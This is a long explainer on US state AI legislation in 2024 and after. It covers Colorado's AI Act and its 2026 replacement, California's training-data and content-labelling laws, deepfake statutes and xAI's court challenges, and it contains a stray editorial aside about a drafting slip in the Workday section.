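# US state AI legislation in 2024 beyond California's SB 1047

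## What AI laws did US states pass in 2024, and why did states act first?

In 2024, US state legislatures passed between 99 and 131 laws on artificial intelligence, depending on the count, while Congress passed no general AI law. Most of the state laws were narrow, such as those banning faked videos of candidates before an election or setting up a committee to study AI. Colorado's SB 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, was the country's first broad AI statute. It aimed to address discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. California passed several laws on training data, deepfakes (realistic AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video) and the labelling of AI content. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the state's most famous AI bill, SB 1047, which dealt with the safety of very large AI models.

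States can pass AI laws without permission from Congress because each has general authority to make law for its residents on crime, employment, consumer protection and much else. Congress can override state law with federal law (federal preemption), but in 2024 there was no general federal AI statute. Courts can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution. Because lawsuits are slow, challengers often first ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks the law while the judge decides the case. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), a federal judge blocked one of California's new deepfake laws in October 2024, two weeks after Newsom signed it.

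The more ambitious state laws divide duties between developers, who build or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, who use them. If a supermarket chain screens job applicants with a vendor's software, the vendor is the developer and the chain is the deployer.

### Why Congress was not first

Stanford HAI counted 221 AI bills in Congress in 2024, up from 171 the year before, and four of the 221 passed. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Hooshidary, Canada and Clark, 2024), written for the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' nonpartisan research body, records that even modest bipartisan proposals stalled, including several on how federal agencies should manage their own AI. In August 2026, the law firm Epstein Becker Green still found no comprehensive federal AI law in its *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up*.

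More than sixty state lawmakers signed an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, saying they were acting because they expected Congress not to. They pointed out that the last major federal data privacy law dates from 1998. States also had experience passing data laws. The software industry's trade group BSA notes in its *2024 State Summary on AI* (2024) that all 50 states passed laws on notifying consumers of data breaches between 2002 and 2018, and that 20 states enacted comprehensive privacy laws between 2018 and 2024.

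The obvious trigger for states to act in 2024 was generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or speech on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by BSA's count state AI bills rose from 191 in 2023 to 693 in 2024. It was also a presidential election year. At NCSL's summit that August, 87% of attendees thought existing laws were inadequate to address AI's threat to elections, according to State Affairs' *NCSL* report, though people who attend such sessions are not a random sample.

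Legislators also worried about biased decisions, though some of the evidence they had was allegation. The best-known case was Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, a large maker of human resources software. Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he was rejected more than 100 times after applying for jobs through Workday's AI-based hiring tools. He alleges that the tools disfavour applicants who are Black, disabled or over 40. Workday told The Record that the suit was without merit, as reported in *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*.

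Single-party control of state governments may have helped a little, but it can't explain much of why states acted first. NYU CSMaP's *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024) offers this explanation, finding that the 40 states with a "trifecta", where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers, enacted 89% of the year's technology laws. That is not far above their 80% share of all states.

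### How many bills, and how many laws

NCSL's analyst Heather Morton had counted more than 300 state AI bills by the end of June 2024, News From The States reported. NCSL counts many kinds of bills, and its *AI Legislation Trends Across the States* (2025) groups them into categories ranging from private-sector use to studies, appropriations and energy. According to the legislators' open letter, 31 states, plus Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, enacted AI laws or adopted resolutions over the full year. Resolutions are usually not binding, so that figure is a generous measure of lawmaking.

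MultiState, a firm that tracks bills for clients, provides the most useful second count. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* page gives 99 laws and 635 bills in 45 states. Other totals differ, largely because trackers define "AI bill" differently.

| Tracker | Bills introduced, 2024 | Laws enacted, 2024 | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 635 | 99 | Anything its clients follow as AI, including study committees, budget items, self-driving vehicles and facial recognition |
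| BSA | 693 | 113 | "AI-related" legislation, not further defined |
| Stanford HAI | not given | 131 | Laws whose final text contains "artificial intelligence", plus others on MultiState's list |

A keyword rule can pick up laws that are mostly about other things. Among the 2024 laws that Stanford HAI profiles is a Massachusetts act that puts $1.26 billion into information technology, of which $25 million is for AI. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tried to filter out such cases in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026). They dropped budget bills and set a threshold of relevant keywords, because a single mention could otherwise pull in bills such as an Arizona pornography bill that refers once to facial recognition. The choice of rule can greatly change the count. For 2025, NCSL tracked 1,033 AI bills, while Future of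 Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) tracked 210, because it kept only those focused on industry.

Published totals also change. In September 2024, MultiState's *Summer School* newsletter gave a total of 694 bills, about 60 more than the firm's final figure, so the firm must have removed some later.

Few AI bills became law mostly because few state bills of any kind do. On average, less than 15% of state bills pass, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), and its 2024 totals for AI bills work out at just under 16%. Some of the gap between bills introduced and laws enacted is due to double counting, because New York and several other states often introduce the same proposal in both chambers. The number of bills is a decent measure of legislators' interest in AI but a poor guide to what companies have to do.

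State AI legislation has kept growing by that measure. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025. Legislators introduced more than 1,500 bills in 2026, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) from the startup advocacy group Engine. By July 1, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

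### What the laws required

Deepfakes dominated. BSA counted 71 deepfake laws in 2024, which would be more than three-fifths of all the AI laws on its list.

Alabama's election deepfake law is typical. According to Stanford HAI's summary, it makes it a crime to distribute deceptive AI-generated media within 90 days of an election with intent to mislead voters or harm a candidate. A first offence is a misdemeanour, and a repeat offence can be a felony. The law exempts news reporting, satire and anything with a clear disclaimer. These exemptions matter because laws that punish political speech are vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. Five states had election deepfake laws before 2024: California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas and Washington. Another 12 or 15 states passed them in 2024 (the Stanford report gives both numbers).

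Laws on sexual deepfakes spread further. By the same report's count, 25 states had laws that protect everyone from AI-made intimate images, and five more had laws that protect only minors. These laws are also easier to defend, since people don't need sexual deepfakes to take part in public debate. States have kept passing both kinds of law, and some now regulate websites as well as the people who make the images. A 2025 Texas law, SB 441, gives apps and sites 72 hours to take down a sexual deepfake after a reasonable request, according to MultiState.

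Tennessee's ELVIS Act (HB 2091, short for Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security), in force since July 2024, added voices to the state's right-of-publicity statute. Such statutes let people control the commercial use of their identity, and Tennessee's already protected a person's name, photograph and likeness. The Act defines a voice to include a simulation of it, so a convincing clone of a singer counts even if the track contains no recording of that singer. It also covers people who distribute software whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. Illinois amended its own publicity statute in 2024, California extended protection to cover digital replicas of dead performers, and NCSL lists a 2025 Arkansas law in the same group.

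As passed in 2024, Utah's SB 149, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, required members of certain licensed professions, such as mental health providers, to tell customers without being asked that they were dealing with AI. Other businesses, such as telemarketers, had to say so only if the customer asked. The Act also makes clear that fraud laws apply to fraud committed with AI. It included an expiry date, which legislators moved in 2025 to July 1, 2027. A second 2025 amendment, SB 226, narrowed the disclosure duties. Licensed professionals now have to disclose AI use unasked only in "high-risk" interactions, for example when the AI gives personal medical or financial advice, and other businesses have to disclose it only in response to a clear and unambiguous question.

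Automated decisions were the hardest subject to legislate on. Governors signed two of the 20 bills that focused on them in 2024, Colorado's Act and Illinois HB 3773, according to Consumer Reports' *State AI Legislation Tracker* (2024). The Illinois law is much narrower. It amends the state's civil rights statute, the Illinois Human Rights Act, and covers only employment. Since January 1, 2026, employers may not use AI in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal if the AI has the *effect* of discriminating on a protected ground such as race or sex. Employers also may not use zip codes as a stand-in for such a ground, and they must notify employees that they use AI for these purposes.

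The word "effect" there brings in disparate impact, the legal idea that a rule or tool can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if no one intended the harm. Texas took the opposite approach in 2025. According to MultiState, disparate impact alone is not enough to show an intent to discriminate under the state's HB 149, so the same hiring tool could be unlawful in Chicago and lawful in Houston.

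Many of the remaining laws set binding rules only for the government, or set none. BSA found that 33 states set up task forces or told existing committees to study AI. Maryland required state agencies to list their high-risk AI systems and carry out impact assessments, which are written reviews of a system's purpose, data, performance and risks of discrimination.

### Connecticut's failed bill and Colorado's successful one

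The Colorado Act originated largely in Connecticut. In autumn 2023, dozens of legislators from around the country joined a bipartisan working group on AI. Its steering committee included James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, and Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of Colorado's Senate, who already knew each other from work on data privacy. Maroney wanted to write a national template, and in February 2024 he introduced SB 2, a 37-page bill.

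Connecticut's Senate passed a slimmed-down version of Maroney's bill on a party-line vote. Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, worried that it would stifle innovation and put the state at a competitive disadvantage. After a reported veto threat, the House never voted on it. Colorado's legislators passed Rodriguez's version the day after the Connecticut bill failed, on the last day of their session. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* describes it as borrowing heavily from Maroney's. Connecticut has since adopted a narrower requirement. Since October 1, 2026, certain employers have had to disclose whether AI contributed to mass layoffs, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

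Maroney's text may have originated with Workday, an HR tech company. Matt Scherer, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that Colorado's bill "basically has its origins in model legislation written by an HR tech company", referring to Workday. Workday officials replied that they had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado, and they congratulated Governor Jared Polis on signing the bill.

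Decent evidence supports part of Scherer's claim. Early in 2024 The Record obtained a confidential Workday model bill and found very similar language in bills in six states, including Connecticut. Maroney confirmed that Workday had sent him the model and that he had considered its ideas. Workday did not lobby in Colorado, but its language could have reached the state anyway, because legislators copy from each other. The company says it also did not lobby on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island, where bills matched its text.

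The later study by Pham and colleagues cuts the other way. They compared 1,804 state and federal bills with the Workday model, sentence by sentence, and called a bill highly similar if at least ten of the model's sentences had a close match in it. SB 2 fell short, and Colorado is not among the states where they found a match. I wouldn't be the first reader to find that

 — that unfinished last sentence is a drafting slip and should be cut. The paragraph continues:

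But the researchers used only the latest version of each bill and trimmed long bills to the passages around their keywords, so they may well have compared Workday's model with the slimmed-down SB 2 rather than the February draft that The Record had read.

Colorado also dropped the wording that critics disliked most. Workday's model applied only to tools built or modified to be the "controlling factor" in a decision. Scherer had called that a loophole that could defeat the whole law, since an employer could always say that a human had the final word. Colorado's Act covers systems that are a "substantial factor", which is a much easier test to meet (Foley & Lardner, *Colorado Passes New AI Law to Protect Consumer Interactions*, 2024). The two texts still share a basic design. Both rely on impact assessments that a company can carry out itself, with no independent audit, and neither lets individuals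 sue. In August 2024, Workday was still recommending impact assessments and separate duties for developers and deployers (Laufer, *Workday's Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level*, 2024). So Scherer was probably right about where the Act's structure came from, but his claim is much weaker if he meant its wording.

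## How was Colorado's AI Act meant to work, and why was it repealed before it took effect?

The Colorado AI Act was meant to make companies look for discrimination in advance. Civil rights law mostly works after the fact, when someone who lost out on a job suspects discrimination and sues. That is hard to do when software ranked the applicants, because they rarely know how it ranked them, or even that it did. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations, legislators postponed it in 2025, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a much narrower law before anyone had enforced it.

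A woman in Denver might apply for a job at a supermarket chain that uses a vendor's software to rank applicants. A recruiter might then look at the ranking and reject her.

### Which decisions the Act covered

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 covered "consequential decisions", meaning those with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets something, or on its cost or terms. The decision had to concern education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

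The software also had to be a high-risk AI system, one that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in it. A substantial factor had to come from an AI system, assist in making the decision and be *capable* of altering the outcome. The ranking meets that test even though a recruiter made the final decision, and even if the recruiter would have rejected her anyway. The Act exempted software for narrow procedural tasks. It also exempted everyday tools such as calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers, but only if they were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so this exemption excluded little that the high-risk definition didn't already exclude.

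The Act targeted algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people on a protected ground. The grounds included race, sex, age and disability, and less familiar ones such as limited proficiency in English. Software that marks down women's names would be differential treatment. Software that never uses an applicant's sex but still screens out far more women than men would have a differential impact, also known as disparate impact.

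If 100 men and 100 women apply to the chain, and the software shortlists 50 of the men and 30 of the women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 30%/50% = 0.6. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of disparate impact. The rule is only a screen, because a low ratio can arise by chance when few people apply, and an employer can defend a tool by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Federal agencies are also less likely to act on a low ratio now, because President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Workers can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991.

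Colorado's Act set no numerical threshold, so a ratio of 0.6 would only have been a warning sign. The word "unlawful" presumably tied the definition of algorithmic discrimination to existing discrimination law. If so, a ranking the chain could justify under that law would not have counted.

### What companies had to do

Developers and deployers would both have had to use "reasonable care", a standard from negligence law, to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The chain would not have broken the law just because its software had a disparate impact, but it could have done so by never checking for one. A company that followed the Act's more specific requirements would have received a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, so the attorney general would have had to produce evidence to the contrary.

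The vendor, as developer, had to provide the chain with documentation covering the software's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limitations, how the vendor had tested it for discrimination, and how people should monitor it. The vendor also had to publish a statement on its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If its own testing showed that the software had probably caused discrimination, or a deployer credibly reported that it had, the vendor had 90 days to tell the attorney general and all known deployers.

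The chain had more duties. It needed a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification to the software. The assessment had to cover the risks of discrimination, what the chain had done about them, and how it monitored the software after launch. If the chain discovered that the software had caused discrimination, it too had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

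The applicant herself would have seen little of this paperwork. The attorney general could demand the impact assessment, but the public could not get it from the state through an open records request. What she would have got is:

- notice, before the decision, that the chain was using a high-risk AI system, with a plain-language description of it;
- after the rejection, the principal reasons for it, including how and how much the software had contributed, and what data it had used from which sources;
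- a chance to correct wrong personal data;
- a chance to appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

The Act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the risk programme, the impact assessment and the public statement if they used the software as the developer intended, did not train it on their own data and passed on any suitable impact assessment from the developer. They still owed applicants the same reasonable care, notice, reasons and appeal as larger deployers did. The Act treated insurers already under Colorado's rules on algorithms as compliant, along with banks whose regulators imposed equivalent requirements.

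Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, under the state's consumer protection statute. Companies had an affirmative defence if they could prove that they had found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that they otherwise followed either both NIST's framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent framework. The applicant could not sue under the Act, but she kept any claims she had under existing discrimination law, and the presumption of reasonable care did not apply to those claims.

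### The objections

Polis was the Act's most important critic. Health Law Advisor quotes a letter he sent to legislators on the day he signed the Act, in which he described Colorado as among the first states to try to regulate the AI industry on such a scale. He complained that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, while this one regulated results regardless of intent. He also worried that complex compliance rules would burden developers and deployers, and said he would prefer a federal law.

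The complaint about intent is weaker than it sounds, because the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in 1971, so an employer could already lose a case without having meant to discriminate. The Act also required only reasonable care. It did add a new duty to look for discrimination, and extended that duty to software vendors and to areas such as legal services. Polis's concern about compliance is stronger. Every deployer above the size limit needed a programme, an assessment and a set of notices for each high-risk system (or group of similar ones), even without any sign that it discriminated.

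The Colorado Technology Association, a trade group, objected that the Act's terms were vague and that people could appeal any adverse decision. The right of appeal covered only the eight areas, but that was not much of a limit in hiring, where a chain that gets 5,000 applications for 100 jobs makes 4,900 adverse decisions. The attorney general could clarify the Act through rules but did not have to, so companies could not count on getting answers. In a marked-up copy of the Act, BSA (2024) proposed limiting "high-risk" to systems with the intended purpose of making a consequential decision. That definition would have been clearer, but it might have let an employer use a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants without the Act applying.

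Some advisers to employers disliked the reporting duty most. An employment law newsletter on JD Supra (2024) called it a requirement for "confessions of guilt" and predicted internal disputes over whether a tool was covered. The objection has some merit, because a company that tests its software thoroughly is more likely to find something it must report, which discourages testing. The Act partly offset this by giving a defence to companies that find and fix violations.

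Consumer advocates, by contrast, thought that the exemptions were too wide and that enforcement was weak because it depended on one office. They were right that the applicant would have had to hope the attorney general took an interest in her case. But the written reasons would have given her evidence to take to a lawyer, which rejected applicants usually lack.

### How the Act came undone

Legislators tried to amend the Act in spring 2025 and failed. They tried again at a special session in August, when the Act's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, reached a tentative deal with consumer groups and technology companies. The deal collapsed over how to divide liability between developers and deployers. Legislators instead delayed the Act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

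On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which was already suing California over a different AI law, sued in federal court in Denver. It asked for a preliminary injunction, according to Proskauer. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026) reports that xAI argued an AI model is a form of protected expression. On that view, a duty to prevent disparate impact forces a developer to change what its model expresses.

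The argument fits the supermarket example poorly, because a ranking of job applicants looks much more like part of a hiring decision, which states have long regulated, than like an opinion. xAI's main product, Grok, is also a general-purpose chatbot. The Act exempted chatbots with a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless someone used them as a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so how far it applied to xAI would have depended heavily on how customers used Grok.

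The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In line with a December 2025 executive order against such laws, it challenged the Act under the Equal Protection Clause, which limits when governments can treat people differently by race or sex, rather than on free speech grounds. The department objected that companies would have to prevent even unintentional disparate impact, and that the Act excused some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". It argued in its court filing, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026), that developers would therefore have to "discriminate based on race, sex, religion, and other protected characteristics".

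The argument about disparate impact would also count against federal employment law, which contains the same kind of liability. It also assumes that the only way to fix a skewed ranking is to adjust scores by sex or race. The vendor could instead drop a factor that hurts women and doesn't predict job performance, such as an unbroken work history. The diversity argument has a firmer basis in the Act's text, because the definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded using a system solely to expand an applicant pool "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Read literally, though, that exclusion covers finding more applicants, not choosing among them.

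No court ruled on the dispute before legislators repealed the Act. Accounts of how enforcement stopped differ, though both could be true. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order on April 27. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, says Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the Act that summer.

The replacement bill, SB 26-189, was under deliberation on May 1 and passed on May 12, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Polis signed it on May 14. CBS News reported that it had broad bipartisan support. Rodriguez, who sponsored both bills, called his earlier one "pretty aggressive" and said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time".

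The lawsuit probably affected the timing more than the outcome. Polis had asked for changes on the day he signed the Act, and legislators had been trying to agree on them for two years. By April 2026, the Act was less than three months from taking effect and the federal government was opposing the state in court, so another failed negotiation would have had much more serious consequences.

Read literally, the repeal may have left the 2024 Act's duties in force for six months. Nearly all of SB 26-189, including the part that replaces the old text, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and nothing in it moves the Act's start date of June 30, 2026. But only the attorney general could enforce those duties, and he had said that he would not. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the Act remained a political target in July 2026, when a Trump administration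 proposal against state AI laws singled it out.

### What the applicant loses and keeps

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* is mainly a disclosure law. It covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data to produce outputs such as scores, rankings and recommendations for decisions about people. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out, along with the risk programme and the impact assessment.

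| | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None in this law |
| Impact assessment | Yearly | None |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice before the decision | Normally direct to the applicant, with a description of the system | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after rejection | Principal reasons, the AI's contribution, data types and sources; no deadline | Description of the decision and the AI's role within 30 days; data types and sources on request |
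| Correcting data | Yes | Yes, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Exemption for small deployers | Partial, under 50 employees | None |
| Right to sue under the law itself | No | No |

The 2024 Act would have required the chain to check whether its software was shortlisting 30% of women and 50% of men. Losing that check is the change that matters most to our applicant, though she might never have noticed the loss. Under the 2026 law, the chain can avoid finding out about such a gap, and her explanation letter will not reveal it because the letter concerns only her.

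The applicant must also meet a harder test than under the 2024 Act, which required only that the software's output could have altered the outcome. Under the new law, the software must "materially influence" the decision, meaning its output must be more than a minimal factor and must also affect the outcome. If the recruiter can show that he would have rejected her anyway, the new law may not apply.

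Some of what she keeps has improved. A human reviewer must now be trained, consider the primary evidence, have authority to overturn the decision and not simply default to the software's output, none of which the 2024 Act required. But "commercially reasonable" could be a large loophole for an employer that rejects thousands of people.

The new law also addresses how the chain and the vendor share liability, the issue on which the 2025 deal failed. If the applicant sues under Colorado's existing discrimination law, the court assigns each company its share of the fault. The vendor is liable only if the chain used the software as the vendor intended or marketed it. The law also voids contract clauses that make one company cover liability for the other's discrimination, and Holland & Knight (2026) told companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately because of this change. The risk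 of liability could make vendors more careful even without a duty of care, but only if applicants find enough evidence to sue.

State enforcement looks modest. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, he must generally give it 60 days to do so before taking action. He can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee.

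### The rules and the lawsuit

The new law requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by January 1, 2027. His office published a first draft on August 11, 2026. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) reports that the draft offered two candidate tests for when software counts as more than a minimal factor, one with a low threshold and one with a high one.

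A revised draft followed on October 6. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, supported its choice between the two tests but objected to its presumption that software had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the software's output about the person and the decision was consistent with that output. The chain could rebut this, for example by showing that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information about the applicant. Crenshaw argued that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a careful recruiter will often agree with accurate software. That is true, but the chain knows how its recruiter reached the decision and the applicant does not, which is a good reason to make the chain produce the evidence.

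Under the same draft, the applicant could obtain her actual rank or score, and the chain would have to name the sources of its data about her, including individual data brokers, schools and former employers. The Chamber wanted to limit both disclosures to general categories, citing trade secrets and the difficulty of tracing data through several vendors. It also wanted at least twelve months to comply after the final rules. Weiser's office had offered only a statement that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also complained about the short timetable at the hearing stage. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) thought the draft was too weak, and its lawyer testified on October 26 that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility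 for harm.

On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, was still telling organizations, including nonprofits and businesses of any size, to expect the law to take effect on January 1. The main legal uncertainty is xAI's suit, which could delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suit was continuing in October. The new law removes most of what the Justice Department's Equal Protection claim challenged, because it contains no duty to prevent disparate impact. xAI could still argue that the disclosure duties compel speech, but the new law is much less demanding than the one xAI sued over.

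## What do California's 2024 AI laws require, and have they survived in court?

In 2024 California passed several narrow AI laws rather than one broad law like Colorado's. Its law on training data is in force and survived a first court test in March 2026. Its law on labelling AI content took effect in August 2026, and legislators rewrote it about eight weeks later. The two most ambitious laws on election deepfakes have fared badly in federal court.

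Governor Gavin Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI in 30 days, according to his statement *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), although it lists 18. He released the statement on the day he vetoed SB 1047. Some of the bills are small, such as one that gives state law a single definition of AI and another that sets up a working group on AI in schools. The bills that matter most to AI companies concern training data, labels and deepfakes.

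### Training data

Developers often don't disclose what text, images and other material they use to train generative AI models. AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires them to post on their websites a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The law applies to free and paid generative AI systems that Californians can use, including models released as far back as 2022, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). A company that fine-tunes someone else's model for public use can also count as a developer.

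The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists twelve things that the summary must cover:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
3. roughly how many data points they contain;
4. what types of data points these are;
5. whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
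7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers rather than individuals;
9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data;
10. the period of collection, and whether collection continues;
11. when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether development involved synthetic data, meaning data generated artificially.

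The disclosures may not tell a novelist whether a company trained a model on her books. She can learn that the datasets include copyrighted material, but that is true of nearly every large language model.

Civil Code section 3111, as published by Public.Law, exempts three kinds of system: those whose sole purpose is security and integrity, those whose sole purpose is operating aircraft, and defence or national security systems available only to a federal entity. It does not exempt small developers, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that it has no exemption for trade secrets either.

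AB 2013 is weak on enforcement. It sets no penalty, names no enforcer, and assigns no one to check that summaries are accurate. The attorney general would presumably have to use California's general statute on unfair business practices. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted disclosures, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law. Because the two companies compete fiercely, their disclosures are mild evidence that companies can comply without revealing much. But a company could also reveal little by writing a very vague summary, and the law doesn't define how specific a summary must be.

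### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's xAI sued California on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company made three constitutional claims and asked for a preliminary injunction. It sued Colorado more than three months later.

xAI's main claim was that AB 2013 takes its property, because publishing facts about its datasets would destroy their value as trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because a company has kept it from competitors. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking property without paying for it.

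Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. He faulted xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A company has to describe a secret to prove that it has one, but courts can accept such evidence under seal, so xAI had little excuse for not being specific.

xAI may have a better argument about its older models. The *Monsanto* decision also held that a company has no takings claim over data it submits knowing that the government may disclose it. California can say something similar about models released after Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024. It is harder to say about a model from 2023, when the law did not exist.

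xAI's second claim was that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. Courts apply a more lenient test to laws that require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. xAI argued that AB 2013 doesn't qualify for this test, partly because the law exempts some kinds of systems and partly because concern about AI bias, a politically charged subject, helped motivate it.

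The Institute for Law & AI finds the point about exemptions weak and notes that the statute doesn't require disclosures about bias. That seems right. The number of data points in a dataset is not controversial. Disclosing the use of copyrighted works could embarrass a company or help someone suing it, but the disclosure would still be factual. The title of The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) indicates that Bernal also thought xAI was unlikely to win on this claim.

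Finally, xAI argued that the law is unconstitutionally vague. This is in tension with its trade secrets claim, because if "high-level summary" is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose, the company can probably write one that omits its secrets.

The ruling did not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction normally requires showing that success is likely. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and filed its opening brief in May.

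California replied in July that the law governs "classic commercial speech", because the information helps consumers choose between AI models (brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supports the state and argues for the relaxed test in its own brief (described in the institute's *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). CAIDP expected a decision by the end of 2026. Under Bernal's ruling, the state can enforce the law in the meantime.

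### One image and its labels

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, is supposed to help people tell whether images they see online are real, for example when a neighbour posts an AI-generated photo of a local bridge collapsing in a flood.

As legislators passed it in 2024, the Act could have helped her in three ways. The first was a visible label, or "manifest disclosure". The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) required the generator's provider to offer the man the option of adding a clear statement that AI made the image, but a hoaxer would have declined it.

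Second, the provider must embed a hidden label, or "latent disclosure", whether or not the user wants one. It carries provenance data: the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. Third, the provider must offer a free detection tool. A person can upload an image or paste a link, and the tool reports any provenance data it finds.

The Act covered image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users, but not AI-written text. It was due to start on January 1, 2026, but a 2025 law, AB 853, delayed it to August 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) reports that the duties began on that date.

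On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1000, which changed these requirements immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) compares the two versions. SB 1000 removes the visible label option and the million-user threshold, so a hobbyist who builds a public image generator now has to comply. The hidden label is still required, and must now also indicate whether AI created the content or only altered it. The detection tool is now called a "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate because it checks for labels and can't tell whether an unlabelled picture is fake.

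The bill drops the label that people can see. Its findings, in the text published by CalMatters (2026), warn that trust suffers when visible and hidden labels conflict. That is a reasonable worry, but the law now helps people only if they think to check the image.

She also has to know which provider's tool to use, and she might have to try several, because each tool only has to recognise content from that provider's own system. If none of them finds anything, the bridge may really have collapsed, the man may have used a different generator, or the label may have been lost.

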